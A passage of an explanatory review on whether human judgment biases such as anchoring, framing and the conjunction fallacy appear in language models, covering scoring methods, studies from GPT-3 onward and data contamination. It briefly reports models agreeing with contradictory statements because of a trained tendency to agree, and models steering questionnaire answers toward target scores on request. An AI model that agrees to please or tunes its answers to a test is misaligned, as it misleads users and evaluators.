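# Do human-like judgment biases in language models persist across subjects and wordings?

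## Judgment biases and how they are measured in language models

A judgment bias is a systematic shift in an answer caused by a change in the question that should make no difference. For example, people who have just seen a high number give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity, and people who refuse a gamble described one way accept the same gamble described another way. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems, and since 2022 researchers have given the same kind of problem to large language models. The models reproduce some of the human errors, lack others and reverse a few. How much these findings help predict a model's next judgment depends on how consistently they hold when the wording, subject or model changes.

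### The human biases

Many of the problems originated with the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which generally work but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They compared this to judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which is a fair guide because nearer objects tend to look sharper, but leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility. One such heuristic is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seeing a car overturned by the roadside, for example, temporarily raises people's estimate of how likely accidents are. Carelessness does not explain all of the errors, since several persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers.

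Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number mentioned beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped at. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65.

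The framing effect is a change in people's willingness to take risks when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain one. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain one.

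They explained this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with diminishing sensitivity as the amounts grow. For example, the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option, while 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The same theory includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. People show it when they decline an even bet to win or lose the same sum. Effects of phrasing unrelated to gains and losses, such as the effect of relabelling the answer options, are better called wording effects.

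The conjunction fallacy is the judgment that "A and B" is more probable than "A" alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe it as a breach of perhaps the simplest law of probability. Their best-known example is Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice and has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount that 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller when these were the only two options. That answer is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

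The sunk cost effect, also studied as escalation of commitment, is the tendency to continue a course of action because of what has already been invested in it. Suppose a firm has spent nine million dollars on a product and needs one million more to finish it when a rival releases a better one. A manager shows the effect if they spend the last million because of the nine already spent, but would not otherwise have spent it on such a poor prospect. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. For example, an employee who would choose pension fund B if starting afresh stays in fund A after years of enrolment, even though switching is free. Later test batteries also include confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes.

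### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a large set of numerical parameters whose values are set in two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. People wrote most of that text, and *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) argues that a model can inherit human biases from it. The text also includes psychology textbooks that discuss Linda and the disease problem, so a model's answer may result from contamination, meaning that the question or the published result was in its training data. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, which can create other habits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes models that agreed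 with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and lists a trained tendency to agree among the likely causes.

To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but at higher values it sometimes draws less probable ones. The same model can therefore produce option 5 in seven runs out of ten and option 6 in the other three for the same question.

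Repeated runs of one model are all draws from the same probability distribution. Lin gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow. The 152 students who read the first version of the disease problem had separate histories, so their disagreements gave information about how people vary. More runs of a model measure its distribution more precisely, but they don't show whether a different story with the same structure would have produced the same shift. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of seven models, therefore treats each question, rather than each run, as one observation. The study used 12,350 calls to the models, but each test of a single bias was based on five questions.

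A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because an experimenter can give it both versions of a problem in separate conversations, with no record of the first in the second. A person who had just read the version in which 200 people are saved might well recognise the version in which 400 die as the same problem.

### The paired-prompt test and its scores

Most of the research uses some form of paired-prompt test, in which two versions of one question, a control and a treatment, differ only in the feature expected to cause the bias. In an anchoring example from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), the prompt casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control, the model picks an allocation from eleven options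 between 0% and 100%. The treatment adds only a question, just before the choice, asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A program supplied the 87, which has no bearing on how much the promotion deserves. The model answers each version in a separate call.

Kraishan turns such a pair into a signed bias score:

*s* = *k* × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (*n* − 1)

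Here *n* is the number of answer options, and *k* is +1 if the bias would move people up the scale and −1 if it would move them down. Suppose a model's answers average 5.0 in the control and 6.6 after the high anchor. The difference is 1.6 on a scale ten steps long, so *s* is +0.16. For a low anchor, *k* would be −1, so a fall from 5.0 to 3.4 would also score +0.16. A positive score means that the model shifted in the same direction as people would, a score near zero means that the bias is absent, and a negative score means that the model shifted the opposite way. The figures in this example are invented, but the score is close to Kraishan's average for anchoring, which was +0.163.

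Averages of *s* can hide shifts that cancel out. A model that shifts up by 0.3 on half the questions and down by 0.3 on the rest will average zero, even though the irrelevant feature affects every answer. Kraishan therefore also reports the absolute size of the shift. This figure can overstate the effect, because random variation between runs can push it up but never below zero.

Other studies use the same logic with different formulas. In its simplest form, the metric of Malberg and colleagues divides the difference by the larger of the two answers instead of the length of the scale. Answers of 5 and 7 on the eleven-option scale therefore differ by 0.29, where Kraishan's formula gives 0.20. Although both metrics run from −1 to +1, their scores are not comparable. For questions with distinct options, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a score equal to the share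 of treatment answers that pick a target option minus the share of control answers that do. By that rule, the students in the disease problem score 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50 for the certain programme. Neither version of that problem is neutral, however, so which one to call the control is a matter of convention.

Anchoring has a measure of its own, which suits questions with an open numerical answer. The anchoring index expresses the movement of the estimates as a share of the movement of the anchor:

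anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means people give the anchor as their estimate. The wheel of fortune experiment gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman standardized the procedure in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first collected estimates from a group who saw no anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that the anchors for every question were about equally extreme. Their average index was about 0.49, meaning that people's estimates moved roughly half as far as the anchor did. Later human studies mostly found values between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025).

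A signed score of 0.16 does not mean that a model anchors a third as strongly as people do, because the score does not measure the shift against the distance to the anchor. On the budget question, the same shift, from option 5.0 to option 6.6, raises the answer from 40% to 56%. That is 16 of the 47 points between the model's unprompted answer and the anchor of 87, or about 0.34 of the distance. Even two anchoring indexes can differ for reasons other than susceptibility. Chapman and Johnson's (2000) review of the human research, *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, cites evidence that anchors have a stronger effect on questions with a wide range of plausible answers. A model that has the correct figure in memory has no such range. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* takes the absolute value of the index because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions,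 so its total counts those reversals as ordinary anchoring.

### Two meanings of "biased"

Calling a model biased can mean that its answers depart from a norm of rationality, or that they go wrong in the way people's do. Sumita and colleagues define cognitive bias in the first sense, as systematic deviation from a norm, but much of the interest in the subject comes from the second. The distinction is essential for models, though it hardly arises in human research, where the catalogued biases are all departures that people make.

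The norm behind the disease problem is that a preference should not reverse when only the description changes. A model that gambles when the programmes are described in lives saved and takes the certain option when they are described in deaths violates this norm as plainly as the students did, but in the opposite direction. A model that takes the certain option both times respects the norm. It still agrees with 72 percent of the students on the lives-saved version, so an experimenter who asked only that version might report a human-like aversion to risk. Kraishan found shifts of the first kind on five management problems, where all seven models moved against the human direction and the average framing score was −0.336. An auditor who checked only whether these models were framed as easily as people would have passed them.

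### Are the human effects errors?

Critics have long disputed the norms, arguing that some of these "biases" are sensible responses to how experimenters ask their questions. People usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so a subject may reasonably take it as a hint. Chapman and Johnson describe this objection and the standard reply, which is to use anchors that nobody could take for a hint. In one experiment, subjects considered a number built from their telephone number and then estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. In other experiments, even people who called the anchor uninformative shifted their estimates toward it.

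*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds a large anchoring effect overall (a standardised difference of 0.825, which remains large after adjusting for unpublished null results). The effect is smaller or absent for some kinds of anchor, including random numbers. If a number influences estimates less when it is plainly random, then some of the effect psychologists have measured with other anchors was probably people reasonably using what looked like relevant information.

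The Linda problem has drawn a similar objection. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a reader may take plain "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by showing each subject only one of the two statements, so that no contrast would suggest that reading, in a list of five to rank from most to least probable. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that subjects still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, at a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller. Misreading therefore does not fully explain the fallacy. But the fallacy shrinks a good deal when the question asks how many people out of a hundred fit each description, and critics take this as a sign that people may not read "probable" in its mathematical sense.

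Research on language models has inherited these disputes along with the questions. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, a tutorial by computer scientists and a cognitive psychologist, object that this research often borrows one kind of experimental set-up from psychology that already carries implications about human performance. They add that such studies confuse effects with biases and overlook the functions an effect may serve. An effect is a shift in answers, and calling it a bias implies that the answers should not have shifted. The tutorial's summary states the objection without developing it, but the point about functions seems to apply at least as strongly to models as to people. Post-training rewards a model for using what the user has written, and a number in an ordinary request usually matters.

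An ordinary anchoring test cannot distinguish a model that uses information sensibly from one whose estimates drift toward any number it is shown. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) partly addresses this problem by presenting the same high and low numbers to a model in two ways, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a "reliable reference source". It then subtracts the anchoring index for the random number from the index for the reference figure. The difference should be large if the model sensibly follows the reference and ignores the generator, and near zero if it drifts toward any number.

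Lin describes a problem that is harder to avoid through test design. If the prompt is vague about the task, the model may do something the experimenter did not intend, such as computing expected values in a test of attitudes to risk. But a test with explicit instructions may measure only how well the model follows them.

### Three kinds of persistence

A bias found in one experiment may persist in three separate senses. It persists across wordings if it remains when the story stays the same but the phrasing, the order of the options or the answer format changes. It persists across subject areas if, for example, a model that shows anchoring when estimating marketing budgets also shows it when estimating drug doses or sea levels. It persists across models if it also appears in systems from other developers, in later versions of the same system and under other settings, such as a different temperature.

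A bias that is consistent across models may still vary across questions or subjects. In Kraishan's data on loss aversion, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from humans, with an average score of −0.586. But the size of the effect varied so much across the five questions that the 95 percent interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031, and a sixth question might have come out near zero. All five questions were about management decisions, so the results don't show how any of the models would respond to a question about medicine.

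## Experiments that ask models the original textbook questions

The first experiments on judgment biases in language models mostly used textbook questions, worded as psychologists had published them, and treated the model as another participant. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made many of the mistakes people make. The chat models that followed from late 2022 avoided most mistakes on questions with a provably correct answer, but often still chose between gambles as people do. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the results on them are mainly of historical interest.

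### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve well-known problems. At a temperature of zero, the model answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. On the Linda problem, it chose the feminist bank teller. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three puzzles in the cognitive reflection test. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 priced the ball at 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents.

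GPT-3 did better than most people on some problems. In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant has to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

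Several of these results did not hold after small changes to the problems. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, the model chose A and K. In both versions it picked the A and whichever card came last, so its first answer may not have involved logic at all. Another problem describes a city where 15 percent of the cabs are blue and 85 percent are green, and asks about the colour of a cab in an accident. GPT-3 got the original roughly right, but when asked for the probability that the cab was black, it answered 20 percent. It also still answered that the ball cost 10 cents when the puzzle was changed to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is meaningless. People are not known for these errors. Binz and Schulz add that the original problems were probably in GPT-3's training data, and they consider their results on those problems hard to interpret.

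They also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's comparisons between pairs of gambles, this time using the probabilities the model assigned to each option. GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases they looked for. Its preferences changed when outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, it favoured guaranteed outcomes, and it gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did not show the other three, which included diminishing sensitivity to amounts as they grew.

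Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tested a later version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, on five effects. Four of them concern how easily people process something, not errors of judgment, and psychologists usually measure them by reaction time. A model's response time doesn't measure ease of processing, so Shaki and colleagues used the probability the model gave the correct answer, divided by the total probability it gave all relevant answers. Because GPT-3 often put almost all the probability on one answer, they made many of the tasks harder, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a word.

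People recognise a word faster just after reading a related one, which is called the priming effect. Shaki and colleagues tested GPT-3 for this effect by asking whether a spaced-out string of letters could form a word, using 300 target words. For four-letter words in one format, its confidence averaged 0.56 after an unrelated word and 0.76 after a related one. In another format, nothing introduced the first word as a word, and the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. People also compare two things more easily the further apart they are, which is called the distance effect. GPT-3 showed this effect for animal sizes and numbers but not for letters of the alphabet. For months the effect reversed, and GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones.

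Anchoring was the only judgment bias among the five, and the researchers replaced its textbook question because GPT-3 could already recall facts such as the number of African countries, which left no estimate for an anchor to influence. They instead asked for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, in computer code that also contained an unrelated number. That number was between 10 and 29 in half of the 840 queries and between 71 and 90 in the rest. The mean estimates were 41.5 after low anchors and 41.3 after high ones. In a version where the anchors were the lengths of other strings, the mean estimate fell from 45.8 after low anchors to 42.0 after high ones, the opposite of an anchoring effect. The anchoring index, which is the difference in mean estimates divided by the difference in mean anchors (about 61), was roughly zero in the first version and −0.06 in the second.

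This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it looks, because GPT-3 never had to judge whether the true length was above or below the anchor, the step that makes people consider the anchor as a possible answer. Shaki and colleagues also note that they could not reproduce an anchoring effect that Jones and Steinhardt had tested for in a GPT-3 model a year earlier.

### Intuitive errors that grew and then vanished

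Finding out whether such errors fade as models improve requires giving several generations the same test. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave one set of tasks to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people. The set included 150 puzzles modelled on the cognitive reflection test. They used new versions of the puzzles to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers, though each kept one of three familiar structures. In one type, something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, and the question is when the space was half full. The intuitive answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

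The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". As the models grew, they began to give the intuitive wrong answer instead, and then this error disappeared within one generation of models.

| Respondent | Intuitive error | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
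| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

A second test with 50 trick questions gave a similar pattern. Each question contained a false assumption, as in the well-known question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). Text-davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72 percent of cases and identified it in 18 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 identified it in 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 in 88 percent.

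The chat models usually wrote out their reasoning, but this does not explain the whole change. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the puzzles. They suggest that post-training contributed, and that the chat models' training data may have included many similar puzzles. An experiment on text-davinci-003 makes it plausible that exposure to similar puzzles helped. Its accuracy on puzzles about machines making widgets rose from 2 percent to 92 percent when the prompt included two solved examples of the same type. These puzzles have a shortcut, because the correct answer repeats a duration given in the question.

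Even when models answer more questions correctly, their remaining errors may not be human-like. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* compared several GPT-4-era models on reasoning tasks and found that most wrong answers did not match any known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like errors, at 21.7 percent of its answers, compared with 80 percent for text-davinci-003 on Hagendorff's puzzles, which were built around a single tempting mistake.

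### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

Puzzles of this kind have a correct answer, but many judgment biases concern preferences, where "correct" is harder to define. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated preferences from beliefs. They used six published questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept or how long to wait for money, and ten about beliefs, such as the probability of an event. They tested twelve models, released between 2022 and 2024, from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. From each family they chose a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. They collected the answers in 2024, asking each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

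The study sorted each answer into one of three classes. A rational answer follows the rules of probability for updating beliefs and fits expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. A human-like answer is irrational and matches the most common human response. All remaining answers are labeled "other". Binz and Schulz used a broader definition of human-like that also included correct answers.

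One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same choice, between ending with $1,500 and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second, so that combination counts as human-like, while taking the certain option twice counts as rational. Taking the gamble twice is just as consistent but counts as "other", so the scheme treats caution as part of rationality.

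The table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four large advanced models on all six preference questions and on four of the ten belief questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preferences* | | | | |
| Same outcomes as gains or losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Very small chances of $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
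| Short drive to save $5 on a cheap or dear item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Known or unknown mix of balls in an urn | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 now or $110 a day later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| *Beliefs* | | | | |
| Linda problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next toss of a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wason's cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Wheel of fortune (anchoring) | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |

Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. None of these four models repeated GPT-3's mistake on the Linda problem.

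As models advanced, their answers also became more human-like on preference questions but more rational on belief questions. Claude 2 was mostly human-like on one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Across the families, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a rational one about beliefs. Larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones to give a rational answer about beliefs. On preferences, they were 33 points less likely to give a rational answer and 22 points more likely to give a human-like one, though the 22-point difference was not statistically significant.

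For 56 of the 64 combinations of question and large model, the share of human-like answers was either 0 or 100 percent, so the repeated runs added almost no information. The contrast therefore depends on comparing six questions with ten others, and individual models did not always follow it. GPT-4, for example, gave human-like answers every time to a question about drawing beads from urns that the other three large models answered correctly. The comparison by size is also weak for the GPT family, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 but list no parameter count for it. GPT-4o is also newer and scores higher on a broad test of knowledge.

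Their prompts also differ from a paired-prompt test, which puts each scenario in a separate conversation. When a question has two scenarios, the prompt presents both and instructs the model to treat them separately, so the model can detect that they match or recognise a famous pair. The anchoring prompt also tells the model to reach its estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no human-like answers despite this instruction, which suggests that they recalled the correct figure and ignored the wheel.

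### Forecasts and price charts

Bini and colleagues added two tasks from experimental economics that have no stock answer to remember. Both used charts, which only six of the twelve models could read. In the first, the model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Each value followed the rule

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *ρx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *μ* was zero, *ε* was random noise and *ρ* set how strongly each value depended on the one before. With *ρ* at 0, the last value is no guide to the next and the best forecast is zero. With *ρ* at 0.8, the best forecast is 80 percent of the last value. People tend to forecast as though *ρ* were higher than it is, especially when it is low, so they expect a random jump to last.

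The researchers generated 100 series for each of six values of *ρ* and calculated the *ρ* that each model's forecasts implied. When forecasting the next value in a series, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true *ρ*, while the three smaller models made the human error. But the larger models also made the error when they forecast five steps ahead, and when they forecast the next value from a prompt that included the kind of rule behind the series. That information had made no difference to people. Modest changes to a single task were therefore enough to make the larger models' beliefs less rational.

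In the second task, each model saw price charts for 1,000 real stocks, four times each, and chose how much of 1,000 units of money to invest. In the human version, people invested more when the returns that stood out on the chart were high. The larger Claude and Gemini models relied more on these returns than the smaller ones did, which Bini and colleagues interpret as a move toward human preferences. For GPT, the difference was not statistically significant.

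Some of the smaller models had leaned away from the human pattern, so a shift toward it did not always produce a human-like effect in the larger models. For Gemini, the estimated effect of visual salience on investment was −0.030 in the smaller model and 0.023 higher in the larger one, which is still slightly below zero. Only the larger Claude model showed a clearly positive effect of the kind found in people.

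### Why the two might diverge

Bini and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. Post-training on human ratings could pull a model toward human preferences, and more training data and computing power could help it find the correct answer to a question about probability. A simpler possibility is that only some of the questions have a correct answer. The Linda problem has a provably correct answer, which any good explanation of the problem includes. Someone who declines a bet with equal chances of winning $110 or losing $100 has made no factual mistake, and an ordinary adviser might well recommend declining. Training that better captures what people write would then improve a model's answers about beliefs without making its answers about preferences more "rational".

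The pattern in preferences also depends on how an experimenter asks. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o gave the certain sum it considered equal in value to each gamble, instead of choosing between gambles. By this measure it was risk-neutral, valuing gambles at about their average payoff. This does not directly contradict Bini and colleagues, who classed GPT-4o among the smaller models and found those models more rational about preferences. But it makes it harder to attribute a single human-like attitude to risk to the models of that time.

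### Telling a model to be rational

A short instruction might remove a bias that is only a default way of answering. Bini and colleagues began the prompt by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions. These shifts are small, given that the models gave human-like answers to many of the preference questions more than half the time.

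More detailed prompts did not make the models more rational. On the three questions about gambles, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which produced no significant change from the simple instruction. They then tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, followed by a reminder to avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Describing what people choose may also have made those choices more likely, despite the reminder.

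An experiment on loss aversion supports the second reading. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three research reviews, which estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets, and the more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more they showed. The prompt had told them to answer using only the information provided, so part of the effect may come from following that instruction. Even so, the abstracts presented loss aversion as a bias in how people behave, and the models used it to guide their own choices.

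### Repetitions on newer models

Nobody appears to have put the same sixteen questions to models of 2025 or 2026. The closest repetition is *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), which tested six models on 16 classic effects and compared them with a large recent human sample. Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5 of the effects, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 7 each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11. The newest DeepSeek model was the most human-like of the six, but Gemma-4-31B, also a recent model, was the least.

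The individual results support only half of the earlier contrast. On some questions with a best answer, the models made few of the errors people make. All of the models always bet on the more likely outcome in a task where that is the best strategy, compared with 30 percent of people. But the preference effects did not grow consistently with newer models. None of the three DeepSeek models showed the framing effect, because they avoided risk whether the outcomes were gains or losses. The sunk cost effect reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash.

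For all of these figures, each prompt contained a real respondent's earlier survey answers and the model had to reply as that person would, because Zhang and Ma were testing whether models can stand in for survey respondents. Playing that role might have caused an effect to appear or disappear.

More recently, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Wason's cards in English, Hebrew and Russian. The human error appeared only in ChatGPT's Russian answers, and in every other combination of model and language, the models did significantly better than the human control group. The models did make human-like errors on questions about word frequency, which test the availability heuristic, but these errors varied across models and languages.

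### What a familiar question leaves open

Because models may have seen the textbook questions in training, every result on them can be interpreted in two ways. When a model solves the Linda problem, it may have applied the conjunction rule or repeated a well-known explanation. When it chooses between gambles as most people do, it may generally treat losses and gains differently, or it may be repeating the reported majority choice. Testing a newer model cannot show which interpretation is correct, since its training data probably contains even more about the same experiments.

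The difficulty is clearest with anchoring. In Zhang and Ma's version of the question about African countries, three of the models gave the correct number, 54, in 93 to almost 100 percent of their answers. They had nothing left to estimate, so the anchor had almost no effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on new tasks, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. All ten had positive anchoring scores, with uncertainty intervals that excluded zero, so the result on African countries does not show that recent models resist anchors in general.

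## Experiments that disguise the textbook question to rule out memory

A model that has memorised a textbook question can look unbiased if it repeats the correct answer, or biased if it repeats the usual human one. A model may also recognise the form of a psychology experiment and produce the behaviour such experiments usually find, as a person might after guessing what the experimenter was looking for.

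Researchers disguise a textbook question by changing its names, story or content while keeping its structure, to try to distinguish a general bias from memory of the question. If a model still shows the bias, memory of the original wording cannot be the only cause. The result is harder to interpret when the bias disappears, because new content can make a question easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

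### What models know about published questionnaires

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually infer contamination from a model's answers. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for contamination from four well-known questionnaires covering personality, values, moral attitudes and "dark" traits such as narcissism. In one test, they removed the key word from each item and asked the model to supply it. The models gave the exact word 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time.

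The researchers also tested whether the models knew the scoring rules. They showed the model an item with its answer options and asked for the official score of each option, including on reverse-scored items. Random guessing on a five-point scale would miss by 1.6 points on average. The models missed by 0.44 and GPT-5 by 0.01, but Llama 3.1 405B missed by 2.29, worse than guessing. In a final test, the researchers told the model which score to aim for on each item. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

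Not all of this requires memory. Someone who had never seen a personality questionnaire could tell that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion and work out which answer would give a high score. The models also recalled exact wording less well than the other results suggest. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item number, they produced text about as similar to the real item (0.31 on average) as a plain definition of the trait would be (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, so it had probably memorized many of the items.

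These questionnaires do not measure judgment biases. Han and colleagues also told the models what score to produce, so their results show that some models could adjust their answers on a familiar test, but not that they do so unprompted. Models probably know the Linda problem at least as well as they know these questionnaires, because textbooks and websites reproduce the problem and its solution so often.

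### Generated versions of the Linda problem

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked for signs of memory by changing details that don't affect a problem's logic. If the change makes a model's answers predictably better or worse, they say the model has a "token bias", meaning it relies on particular words instead of the logic.

They first generated new conjunction problems by filling templates from lists of real stories, diseases and celebrities. A model may have seen the individual items before, but the combinations are new. In one problem, a hungry woman named Michelle finds her refrigerator empty. The first option is that she buys food, and the second adds a "because" clause written by GPT-4. Whatever the reason, the second option cannot be more probable than the first.

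The researchers then tested each problem in two versions that differed in one planned respect. In one experiment, the model first saw a solved example and then answered one of 500 generated problems. The example was either the Linda problem or a similar problem about a man named Bob. For GPT-4 Turbo, the pairs of answers fell into a two-by-two table:

| | Correct after Bob example | Wrong after Bob example |
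|---|---|---|
| **Correct after Linda example** | *n*₁₁ | *n*₁₂ = 110 |
| **Wrong after Linda example** | *n*₂₁ = 13 | *n*₂₂ |

On the other 377 problems, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, so they give no information about which example helped more. The McNemar test uses only the 123 problems on which the two answers differed. If the choice of example made no difference, these problems should split about evenly between the two cells, like the results of coin tosses. The test statistic is

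*z* = (*n*₂₁ − *n*₁₂) / √(*n*₂₁ + *n*₁₂) = (13 − 110) / √123 ≈ −8.7

Chance alone would rarely produce a value further from zero than about 2. Jiang and colleagues ran many such tests, so they also applied a correction to limit the share of false positives.

The table below shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when Bob replaced Linda in the example. It also shows the results of a separate experiment on 100 problems about celebrities, in which an ordinary name replaced the famous one and the model saw no solved example. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

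| Model | Fall with Bob | Fall with Bob, reasoning step by step | Gain without celebrity name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.2 | 21.2 | 10 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 (n.s.) | 8.4 | 16 |
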